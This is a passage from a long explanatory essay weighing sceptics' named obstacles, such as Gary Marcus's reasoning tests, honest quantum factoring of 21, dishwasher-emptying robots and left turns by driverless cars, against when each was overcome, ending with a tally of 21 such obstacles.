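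Marcus did make a forecast, however, when he offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find such failures. Marcus would almost certainly have won, since Bing Chat was making mistakes that same month on the sentences Davis used to test translation.

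Nearly any system would lose such a bet. Alexander put the 15 questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. People make mistakes too, so finding some failures doesn't show whether a system understands. How often it fails, and how hard a critic has to look for failures, would be better evidence. Marcus conceded that "absolute howlers" might become rarer, but he said there had been "zero qualitative change" up to 2022.

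Critics sometimes reported mistakes that newer models no longer made. In February 2025 Marcus reported that ChatGPT had left several states out of a table of the 50 US states. He had used the free version, which ran a model from the previous May. Someone else gave the same requests to o1, a newer model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It listed all 50 states and made none of the other mistakes Marcus had reported. The claim that nobody has done X is normally the reliable part of these arguments, but in AI it can become outdated within months.

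### How a published failure gets into training

Critics have good reason to distrust a model's success on an old test, because explanations of the right answer end up in the training text, as they did for Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen. Marcus and Davis explained in their article that the sensible way to get a table through a door is to turn it on its side or take off its legs. A model trained on that article may complete the story correctly without being any better at reasoning about how to move furniture.

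Companies also fix failures deliberately, by paying people to write good answers to questions that their models get wrong and then training the models on those answers. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 had once invented various silly explanations for meaningless correlations, such as one involving Donald Trump's tweets, but by March 2022 it replied every time that there was no known reason. This uniformity is what one would expect if somebody had written the reply by hand, though OpenAI could also have trained the model more generally not to make things up.

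Alexander tried a similar question alongside each of Marcus's and saw no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand. A model can fail on an example that is already public. In 2022 Davis asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. He and Marcus had used the question before, but GPT-3 still answered nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes that long to be born.

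Changing the names and numbers in a published question helps a little against leaked answers. Keeping the questions secret is better. Davis wrote 60 Winograd schemas in 2015 and has never published them. Unsolved problems are safest, because they have no known answers to leak.

### "AI has made no discovery"

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why language models, which had memorised a large part of human knowledge, hadn't made even one new connection that led to a discovery. Sceptics have repeated the question ever since. The reasoning is that a person who knew half as much would have noticed something. In this argument, discovery is a test of whether a model understands what it has read.

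On a generous reading, the obstacle lasted four months, until DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023. FunSearch used a language model to write millions of short programs and kept the ones that scored best. One of these found a set of 512 points with no three in a line, in an eight-dimensional version of a well-known puzzle. The largest set mathematicians had found before that had 496 points. A sceptic could fairly attribute much of this result to the search rather than the language model. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao compared working with OpenAI's o1 to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student.

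The result of May 2026 is much harder to discount. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid nearly 2n. By scaling a grid cleverly, Erdős got about:

n^(1 + c/log log n)

Here c is a constant, and the fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the count rises only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved this and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. There are therefore arrangements of arbitrarily many points for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, though nobody had found one in 80 years.

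A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

On the strictest reasonable reading, Patel's obstacle lasted two years and nine months. The idea that models only stitch together what they have read is also hard to defend. The mathematician Joshua Zelinsky noted that an AI proof for another Erdős problem, number 1196, largely departed from the approach in the earlier literature, and he expected it to inspire further proofs.

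These discoveries don't show that Marcus was wrong about reliability, because a model has to find a proof only once. It can fail a thousand times first, and checking shows which attempt worked. People had also already stated the problems precisely, and choosing a good question is a different skill. In medicine or chemistry, someone usually has to run an experiment to find out whether an idea is right.

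### From 8% to 74%, and from 2.5% to 41%

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of difficult questions that specialists wrote across many disciplines. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

The score rose 66 percentage points in 22 months, but two things exaggerate the gain. The exam's makers kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so the first scores were bound to be low. A critic's collection of failures makes the next model look good for the same reason. Claude could also use tools, such as running a program to check a calculation. Neither comes close to explaining a gain that large. The makers had said from the start that a high score would not by itself show that a model could do research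 on its own.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to what Marcus means by reliability. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, video and data analysis, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the freelancer's. Nearly all the projects are secret, so their solutions are unlikely to have leaked. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the next-best models in its comparison.

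A rough calculation shows why a whole project is so much harder than a question. If it takes k steps, each with a chance p of going right, and one mistake spoils the result, the chance of success is:

pᵏ

If a project takes 20 independent steps, all required and all equally likely to succeed, a 2.5% success rate on whole projects corresponds to 83% per step, and 41.3% corresponds to 96%. Completing 90% of projects would require 99.5% per step. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but they show how a system can seem competent at every step and still fail at most projects.

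Nearly seven years after Marcus's first list, the best agent still fails on about 59% of these jobs. Marcus was right that models would remain unreliable even after they could handle his examples. But agents improved sixteenfold on hidden projects in thirteen months, which one would not expect if models had only memorised the answers to published complaints.

It is less clear whether Marcus was right that AI needed different approaches. Today's systems are still built around large language models, which counts against him. But they also learn by trial and error, reason at length and run ordinary software, and he always made an exception for models combined with "symbolic" systems such as ordinary software. In 2022 Alexander gave a 66% chance that human-level AI would arrive without anyone deliberately adding the kind of systems Marcus wanted. That bet would be hard to settle now, because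 the two sides could disagree about whether a model that writes and runs a program counts as having such a system added.

### Bets that are still running

Marcus has tried to state his general claim precisely in advance. In 2014 he proposed a challenge: build a program that could watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it. When Alexander declared victory in 2025, Marcus objected that this challenge was still unsolved. YouTube by then had a button for asking Google's Gemini about a video, but that doesn't show how often the answers are right.

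In May 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that human-level AI would not arrive by the end of 2029. Musk didn't accept. Marcus would have lost if AI could do at least three of five tasks, including following a film, working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Miles Brundage, who had questioned whether AlphaGo was ahead of its time, accepted a bet with Gary Marcus in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. Three of the tasks are to produce, with little or no human help, books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

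The bet is still open, with a little under thirteen months to go. Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, so he needs at least one of those three, and if he gets only one, he needs all seven of the others. The mathematical results of 2026 give him a good case on discovery if the two of them agree to count a famous proof as Nobel-level work, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Several of the other seven tasks require reliability, such as writing legal briefs that cite no invented cases and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

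## When machines fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones

Marcus judged the distance to human-level AI by questions that most adults can answer. Sceptics of quantum computing similarly judge how far off the technology is by arithmetic that a child can do. Hackaday's *Why Haven't Quantum Computers Factored 21 Yet?* (2026) says that quantum computers "cannot even factor 21 yet without cheating".

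The target here is a machine that can break RSA, a common encryption method. An RSA key contains a number, typically 2,048 bits (about 617 digits) long, that is the product of two large primes. Anyone who can find the two primes can read the messages. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find them. Quantum computers use qubits instead of ordinary bits, and a qubit can hold a combination of 0 and 1.

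Sceptics of quantum computing use factoring 21 as a yardstick for progress towards breaking RSA. They are right that factoring 21 is the easier task, because a machine that could break RSA could also do that. But they also assume a long wait between the two, which is the weak part of their argument.

### A dog that factors 35

The sceptics are right about the quantum factoring records. IBM researchers factored 15 in 2001, another team reported factoring 21 in 2012, and an attempt on 35 failed in 2019. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) matched the two successes with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog. The dog barked three times, which gives a factor of both 15 and 21. It also barked five times for 35, giving a factor of the number that the 2019 attempt had failed to factor.

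The joke has a serious argument behind it. The teams that factored 15 and 21 used "compiled" circuits, which the designers had simplified using the answer they already knew. At least one later team factored 15 without that help, according to *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025).

Some of the larger records used specially chosen numbers. In 2024, researchers claimed to have factored RSA-size numbers on a machine made by the company D-Wave, but the two primes in each number were only 2 or 6 apart. If x is the number halfway between the primes and d is the distance from x to either one, their product is:

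N = (x − d)(x + d) = x² − d²

N + d² is a perfect square, and d can only be 1 or 3. Finding the primes requires little more than computing a square root, which would take the 1981 computer about 16.5 seconds. Proper RSA software avoids primes this close together.

Gutmann and Neuhaus propose a fairer test. An outsider multiplies pairs of random primes, each 64 or 128 bits long, and throws the primes away. The experimenters must then factor ten of the products without first simplifying them on an ordinary computer. Passing would be convincing, but the test would be a poor way to track progress, because a quantum computer would probably score zero until it was nearly good enough to break RSA.

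### Why 21 is so much harder than 15

In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (2025), Craig Gidney, who works on quantum computing at Google, showed that factoring 21 on a quantum computer takes 115 times as many operations as factoring 15. People tend to guess that it takes about 25% more work, or perhaps twice as much. Gidney liked Gutmann and Neuhaus's joke and agrees that the published factorings of 21 don't count, but he disagrees with people who conclude that the field has made no progress.

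Most of the work in Shor's method is a series of multiplications that keep only the remainder after dividing by the number being factored. A common choice is to start with a multiplier of 2 and square it each time. For 15, the multipliers are 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Multiplying by 1 takes no work, the first multiplication takes almost none, and multiplying by 4 only rearranges the binary digits, because 16 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. For 21, the multipliers are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, with no 1s and no such shortcut. The circuit for 15 uses 21 two-qubit gates (elementary operations that link two qubits), and the circuit for 21 uses 2,405.

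Every gate can fail. If each one has a chance e of an error, the chance that all G of them work is:

(1 − e)^G

At an error rate of 0.1%, which good machines now reach, the chance that no gate fails is 98% for the circuit that factors 15 and 9% for the one that factors 21. Real machines would do worse, because idle qubits also lose their contents. The design in Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) would need about 6.5 billion three-qubit gates to break RSA. No one expects physical qubits to become reliable enough for that, so the machine has to correct its own errors.

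### How error correction works

Engineers combine many physical qubits into one "logical" qubit. In the surface code, the leading scheme, about half the qubits on a square grid hold the data, and the others repeatedly check whether their neighbours are still consistent. An ordinary computer then works out which errors would best explain the failed checks. The logical qubit's error rate ε follows an approximate rule:

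ε ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the error rate of the physical qubits, and p_th is the threshold, the rate below which the code helps. The code distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without setting off any check. The computer looks for the explanation with the fewest errors, so it can go wrong once (d+1)/2 errors, slightly more than half of d, occur in a line. The chance of that many errors together is roughly p raised to the power (d+1)/2, which explains the exponent.

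When the physical error rate p is above the threshold p_th, a bigger code raises the logical error rate. Below the threshold, every increase of 2 in the code's distance divides the logical error rate by about p_th/p. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024) reports a measured factor of 2.14. The distance-7 logical qubit had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle of checks and lasted more than twice as long as its best physical qubit.

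A code of distance d needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits. The table below uses the rule to extend Google's result, first for qubits of the same quality and then for qubits with about a fifth of the error rate.

| Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical error rate, 2024 qubits | Logical error rate, better qubits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 97 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 17 | 577 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
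| 27 | 1,457 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 51 | 5,201 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |

Many applications need an error rate below about 10⁻¹⁰. Reaching that would require roughly 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit with the 2024 qubits, and fewer than 600 with the better ones. The last figures in the table are unrealistic, because other faults would dominate long before that point. Google found one such fault when it tested a simpler code. Bursts of errors with no known cause occurred about once an hour and kept the error rate from falling below about 10⁻¹⁰.

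### A lull, then a jump

Until the error rate of the physical qubits falls below a threshold, adding more of them doesn't help, and the factoring record stays where it is. Below that threshold, errors fall exponentially as the error-correcting code grows, while the work of factoring grows much more slowly with the length of the number. In Gidney's design, going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits takes about six times as many gates and slightly less than twice as many logical qubits. So a machine that can factor a modest number without shortcuts may need only a few more rounds of improvement to factor an enormous one.

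Bas Westerbaan, who works on encryption at the internet company Cloudflare, thinks that by the time a quantum computer factors even a 32-bit number, the end of RSA will be "uncomfortably close". *If quantum computers were such an imminent threat* (Westerbaan, 2026) also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who compares waiting for small factoring records to expecting a small nuclear explosion first. Fermi's team couldn't produce a partial version of a self-sustaining chain reaction either, but they could track their progress by measuring k, the average number of further fissions each fission caused.

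Extrapolating from the record of quantum factoring gives absurd dates. Cook (2025), in *Extrapolating quantum factoring*, observed that quantum computers went from factoring 15 to factoring 21 in about ten years, a gain of half a bit per decade. At that rate, they would take 20,000 years to reach 1,024-bit keys.

Experiments on a simpler task, storing an ordinary bit on a quantum chip, show the lull and the jump. The group that became Google's quantum team ran them and measured the bit's half-life (Gidney 2025, *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM*).

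| Year | Qubits used | Half-life of the bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 9 | 100 microseconds |
| 2021 | 21 | 3 milliseconds |
| 2023 | 51 | 300 milliseconds |
| 2024 | 59 | 2 hours |

Much of the last jump came from fixing one fault, in which cosmic rays and similar impacts disabled the whole chip. Storing a bit is also easier than storing a qubit, because a qubit is vulnerable to a second kind of error. Gidney expects logical qubits to follow the same pattern. In a comment on Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, he gave a better than 90% chance that some group would reach an error rate of 10⁻¹² per basic logical operation before 2030.

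The logical error rate, and how fast it falls as the code grows, is therefore a much better measure of progress than the largest number factored. In *Landscape of Quantum Computing*, Samuel Jaques of the University of Waterloo adds milestones such as logical qubits that last longer than a second and two-qubit gates on a surface code. Work is moving in that direction. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) appeared in July, and in November Quantinuum reported a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on its Helios machine, according to *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026).

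Sceptics may still be right that RSA has years left. Gidney's design needs just under a million physical qubits. Other estimates are far lower, such as 22,593 in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) and 10,000 in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), but they assume hardware that nobody has yet built at that scale. Jaques thinks current chips are a thousand times too small even for the most optimistic estimates of breaking another common kind of encryption. He reports that Gidney puts the chance of serious quantum attacks by 2030 at around 10%, and Jaques's own figure is a little lower. The thousandfold shortfall he describes is a better argument for the sceptics' view than the fact that nobody has yet done an honest factoring of 21.

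### Moravec's paradox

In AI, people often misjudge even which tasks are harder than others. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get computers to do well on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. If it is right, a sceptic who says that a machine can't even do what a toddler does is mistaking one of the hardest tasks for machines for an easy one.

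Moravec explained this pattern by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for natural selection to make them very good at both. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he argued that people find tasks like arithmetic hard because their brains are poorly adapted to them, not because the tasks are difficult in themselves.

The evolutionary explanation predicts less than it seems to, because a skill that took evolution a long time to produce may still be quick to learn by another method. Machines became good at recognising faces and speech in the 2010s, some years before they could write a competent essay, even though seeing is roughly 100,000 times older than writing.

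A related explanation is that people have little idea how they see or walk. They can describe a plan in chess but not how they recognise a cup. This seriously handicapped programmers who had to write every rule by hand. It should matter less when machines learn from examples. AlphaGo, for instance, learned to judge Go positions whose strength experts couldn't explain.

The supply of examples seems to me the best explanation for the present gap. People have put trillions of words online, but they haven't recorded the forces in their fingers as they dry a glass. The company Physical Intelligence trained its first general robot model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day passes that total before the age of two and a half.

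The paradox may also be partly a selection effect. People rarely remark on tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, or hard for both, such as forecasting next year's share prices. Researchers notice the surprising tasks, which are easy for one and hard for the other, and these create the impression of a general rule.

### Counting coffee mugs

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find simple. For one question, the models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times.

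The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get all four variants in a set right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Claude Fable 5.2, which had done well on Humanity's Last Exam, scored 73.7%.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning apparently does little to help a model that has misread a picture. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on the stricter measure fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 on vision.

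Human volunteers were most accurate on vision questions and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones, while the models showed the reverse order. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Moravec would have expected this result, which counts against using how hard a task is for people to judge how hard it is for machines.

But the researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, so the test can't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also revealed consistent weaknesses, but it too was designed to find them.

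On the questions kept for the final test, individual volunteers were right 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had already dropped any question that fewer than three of the four volunteers solved. The best model got 97.8% on a single try. Nobody tested the volunteers 16 times per set, but if their mistakes were independent, they would have got every answer right in only about a fifth of the sets (0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21). The best models now make fewer mistakes than a typical person on this test, but their mistakes are more surprising because they come in places where people seldom make them.

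By the time these results appeared, AI had already proved famous theorems. Someone who saw counting mugs as an easier version of mathematics would have wrongly expected AI to learn that first. But the same failures matter a great deal for a robot that has to pick up the mugs.

### What the dishwasher demands

Emptying a dishwasher, the task the expert named at the 2017 panel, is harder for a robot than it sounds. The robot has to see clear glasses and shiny cutlery, partly hidden behind one another. It has to grip a wet wine glass firmly enough to hold it but gently enough not to snap the stem. Then it has to find the right cupboard in a kitchen it may never have seen and make room on a crowded shelf.

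The robot also has to handle items nearly perfectly. If it does one load of 40 items a day and handles each item safely 99% of the time, it will get through a whole load without a breakage only 67% of the time, so it will break something about every third day. To break only one item a year, it must fail no more than once in 14,600 items.

Research robots had moved dishes around specially prepared kitchens before 2017. In January 2026 the American company Figure came closer to the full task with a video of a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. The robot worked for about four minutes and, according to the company, without human help. If that counts, the obstacle lasted nine years, and the panellist's two-year forecast was right by a wide margin. But the video shows only one success, in a kitchen the company chose, so we don't know how many attempts failed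 or whether the robot would succeed in someone else's kitchen.

Physical Intelligence addressed that last question in April 2025 by testing a robot in homes that were not in its training data. The robot could put dishes in a sink and tidy a bedroom, but it didn't always succeed. That October, the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and planned to have remote operators take over for chores the robot hadn't learned. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO, a person controlled it throughout, and it needed five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher.

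So far, the robots that work unaided in large numbers of ordinary homes do one job each, such as vacuuming, mopping or mowing the lawn. LeCun's remark in July 2026 that there were still no domestic robots was fair if he meant robots that can do general housework. Robots have not yet solved loading the dishwasher for everyday use.

### A left turn across traffic

Automation has gone much further in driving. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. They described how a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to take in a stream of sights and sounds and judge what everybody else will do. They wrote that this involves so many factors that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows.

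Part of the turn is simple arithmetic. An oncoming car D feet away, travelling at v feet per second, arrives in D/v seconds, and the turn is safe if the truck can finish it in less time than that, with a margin to spare. If the car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet per second, a truck that needs six seconds to turn must have a gap of at least 264 feet. The hard part is knowing what is coming, since a van may be hiding a motorcycle, or the oncoming driver may be about to turn without signalling.

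The evidence in 2004 seemed to favour Levy and Murnane. That March, the American military research agency DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best covered just over seven miles. DARPA held the race again 19 months later, in October 2005, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours.

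The first two races did not involve traffic. In November 2007, DARPA held a third contest on the streets of a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic laws, merge, and turn left across a stream of cars with human drivers. Six teams finished. Three years earlier, Levy and Murnane had named that left turn as an obstacle because they found it so hard to imagine writing the rules for it. The teams managed it largely with rules they had written by hand.

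In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University van steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States, all but about 50 miles, while its two passengers worked the pedals. Google revealed in 2010 that its cars had driven themselves 140,000 miles with someone ready to take over, and in 2015 one of them carried a blind man through Austin, Texas, with no one else in the car. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless ride service to the general public near Phoenix in October 2020.

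It took 13 years to get from the first left turns on an air base to a taxi that anyone in one area could hail, and growth was slow for several years after that. In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its taxis still work only in places the company has mapped and tested, and they get advice from people. Waymo told a US senator that month that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. The assistants respond to requests from the cars and don't normally steer them, but a car that sometimes needs this help can't drive on its own everywhere and in all conditions.

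### Rare events and the cost of errors

A car can drive well for a long time without meeting the situation it can't handle. If a dangerous situation arises once every m miles on average, the chance of not meeting it in n miles is:

e^(−n/m)

A fleet that has driven 140,000 miles, as Google's had in 2010, has an 87% chance of never having met a situation that occurs once in a million miles. Google's engineers could therefore have had an excellent record and no idea how their cars would respond to one. By the summer of 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving more than two million miles a week without anyone at the wheel, and would have met such a situation about twice a week.

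In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her as well and stopped. The taxi then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but the designers hadn't allowed for a person under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up on driverless taxis in December 2024 after spending about $10 billion.

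Waymo's record is much better. Over 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. An analysis of the first 56.7 million miles found 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where left turns happen. Waymo made these comparisons itself, and matching its routes with those of ordinary drivers takes some judgement, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

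Waymo's record is still too short to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles that Americans drive. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, statisticians can usually say only that its true rate is probably below 3/n deaths per mile. That limit falls below the human rate after about 250 million miles, roughly twice what Waymo had driven by then.

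The reliability a machine needs before people will use it depends on what its mistakes cost. A machine that saves s dollars per job and loses C dollars per failure pays for itself only if its failure rate is below s/C. A drafting program that saves $20 a document, and whose errors cost $100 to fix, is worth having even if it fails 15% of the time. A driverless taxi that saves $10 in wages per ride, and whose serious crashes cost $5 million each, has to average at least 500,000 rides per serious crash. This is a large part of why a language model can be useful within weeks of its release, while driverless cars took more than a decade.

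By that measure, household robots should have arrived before driverless taxis, because a broken plate costs very little. The taxis came first, probably because housework is harder for a machine than driving. A car only has to control its speed and direction, on roads that engineers have marked and signposted, and avoid touching anything around it. A kitchen robot has to pick up and move the objects it works with.

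## How often named obstacles fell quickly, and what the count leaves out

The disputes, from flying machines to household robots, include 21 obstacles that somebody named on a known date. In the table below, "required" marks a true prerequisite, and the last column shows whether the sceptic was right for the number of years stated, if any.

| Obstacle, and who named it | Named | Overcome | Standing time | Role | Did the target follow? | Horizon met? |
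| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flyer over 50 pounds (LeConte) | 1888 | Dec 1903 | 15 years | Required | Yes, at once | None given |
| A new metal or force (Newcomb) | Sept 1901 | Never | None | Bypassed | Yes, within 2¼ years | None given |
| A way to stop an aeroplane (Newcomb) | Oct 1903 | Dec 1903 | 8 weeks | Required | Yes, at once | None given |
| Net energy from a nuclear reaction (Rutherford) | Sept 1933 | Dec 1942 | 9¼ years | Required | Yes, 9 years later | None given |
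| Fusion gain above 1 (Lawson) | Dec 1955 | Dec 2022 | 67 years | Required | No | None given |
| World knowledge for translation (Bar-Hillel) | 1960 | March 2023 | 63 years | Required | Yes, for some languages | None given |
| Amateur-level chess (Dreyfus) | 1965 | 1967 | 2 years | Required | Yes, 30 years later | None given |
| Predicting protein shapes before designing proteins (the objection Drexler answered) | 1981 | Nov 2020 | 39 years | Not required | Yes, 33 years before | None given |
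| A fusion plant a utility would buy (Lidsky) | Oct 1983 | Open | 43 years so far | Required | No | None given |
| Judging a Go position (Fotland, Hut) | July 1997 | Late 2015 | 18 years | Required | Yes, within months | No (perhaps 100 years) |
| Searching the whole Go tree (Fotland) | July 1997 | Never | None | Bypassed | Yes, within 19 years | None given |
| A left turn across traffic (Levy and Murnane) | 2004 | Nov 2007 | 3 years | Required | Yes, in one area, 13 years later | None given |
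| Predicting protein shapes before simulating a brain (Myers) | Aug 2010 | Nov 2020 | 10¼ years | Depends on the method | No | Yes (10 years) |
| Winograd schemas (2017 panel) | Jan 2017 | June 2019 | 2½ years | Yardstick | No | Yes (2 years) |
| Emptying a dishwasher (2017 panel) | Jan 2017 | Jan 2026 | 9 years | Yardstick | No | Yes (2 years) |
| Everyday questions (Marcus) | Jan 2020 | March 2023 | 3 years | Yardstick | No | None given |
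| Pictures with several exact details (Vitor) | June 2022 | By June 2025 | 2½ to 3 years | Yardstick | No | No (3 years) |
| A discovery by a language model (Patel) | Aug 2023 | By May 2026 | 4 months to 2¾ years | Yardstick | No | None given |
| An honest factoring of 21 (Gutmann and Neuhaus) | 2025 | Open | About a year so far | Yardstick | No | None given |
| World models (LeCun) | April 2026 | Open | 8 months so far | Said to be required | No | Runs to April 2031 |
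| Domestic robots and a cat's abilities (LeCun) | July 2026 | Open | 5 months so far | Yardstick | No | None given |

Nine of the 21 obstacles fell within ten years and six took longer. Engineers bypassed two, and four are still open.

Eight of the obstacles that have fallen were clearly required for the target, which was reached in every case except fusion power. But the wait ranged from nothing for flight to 30 years for chess, so knowing that a real prerequisite has been met is little help in predicting when the target will be reached. Five yardsticks for AI have also been met, but human-level AI has not yet arrived.

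Few sceptics predicted a specific number of years. Of the five such predictions whose outcomes are now known, three were correct, and two of those three covered only two years.

### Other ways to count

These totals depend on some choices that could reasonably have gone the other way.

| Way of counting | Quick | Slow | Bypassed | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the table above | 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
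| Clock starts at the first known statement | 8 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Clock starts at the last known statement | 11 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Dependable use instead of a demonstration | 6 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Only obstacles named at least ten years ago | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Counting from the first statement of each obstacle changes one result. Rutherford was publicly doubting atomic power by 1923, 19 years before his obstacle fell.

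Measuring from the last time someone stated an obstacle favours the critics of sceptics, because somebody usually repeats a complaint until shortly before it becomes false. Newcomb was still making his argument about size two months before the Wrights flew. Researchers were still testing translation programs on Bar-Hillel's problem in 2020, three years before a general model handled it. Go would be another example if Coulom's 2014 estimate of "maybe ten years" counts as naming the obstacle.

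Requiring dependable use reduces the number of quick cases more. Rutherford's obstacle and the left turn now count as slow, since power stations took 18 years and driverless taxis took 16. Fusion gain and the dishwasher count as still unsolved. Six quick cases remain, and even that count is generous, because Marcus would deny that models dependably answer his kind of question.

The ten-year line matters too, since Rutherford's obstacle and Myers's both fell within a year of it.

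The last row of the table is the most important correction. Nobody named any of the last eight obstacles before 2017, so it is too early to count any of them as slow, and each can only be quick or still open. Of the 13 older obstacles, four fell within ten years, a much less impressive record than nine out of 15.

Obstacles that still stand distort the average in the same way. The 15 that fell had stood for a median of nine years. If the four still standing all last longer than that, the median will be at least ten and a quarter years.

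The rows aren't independent either. Marcus's and Bar-Hillel's obstacles probably fell to the same model, GPT-4, and both protein rows depend on AlphaFold 2. The twenty-one obstacles therefore amount to perhaps a dozen separate tests.

### The doubts that people forget

These cases are famous disputes rather than a random sample, and a dispute is more likely to become famous if the sceptic was embarrassingly wrong. For example, people still repeat a quotation attributed to Newcomb that nobody can trace, but his accurate doubts about passenger airships are almost unknown.

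Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old AI forecasts and found that Dreyfus's 1965 report was largely correct in its criticisms of the AI methods of the time, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers had hardly answered those criticisms. Most accounts of Dreyfus present him as the philosopher who belittled chess programs and then lost to one.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made two skeptical forecasts in 1963 that held up well. He thought first-rate machine translation would need some notion of meaning, which he called a "rather formidable" step that might take time. He also expected that simulating networks of nerve cells would produce no spectacular results within a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Neural networks became the main approach to translation about fifty years later.

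In 1984, during a boom in "expert systems" (programs built from specialists' rules), the AI researcher Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning that expectations were too high and might end in an "AI Winter". Excitement about expert systems peaked soon afterwards. Also in 1984, *Fortune* told its readers that a program combining the knowledge of several medical specialists and outperforming any doctor was almost certainly "years and years away". The prediction was right, but later writers have no story to tell about a magazine correctly predicting that something would not happen soon.

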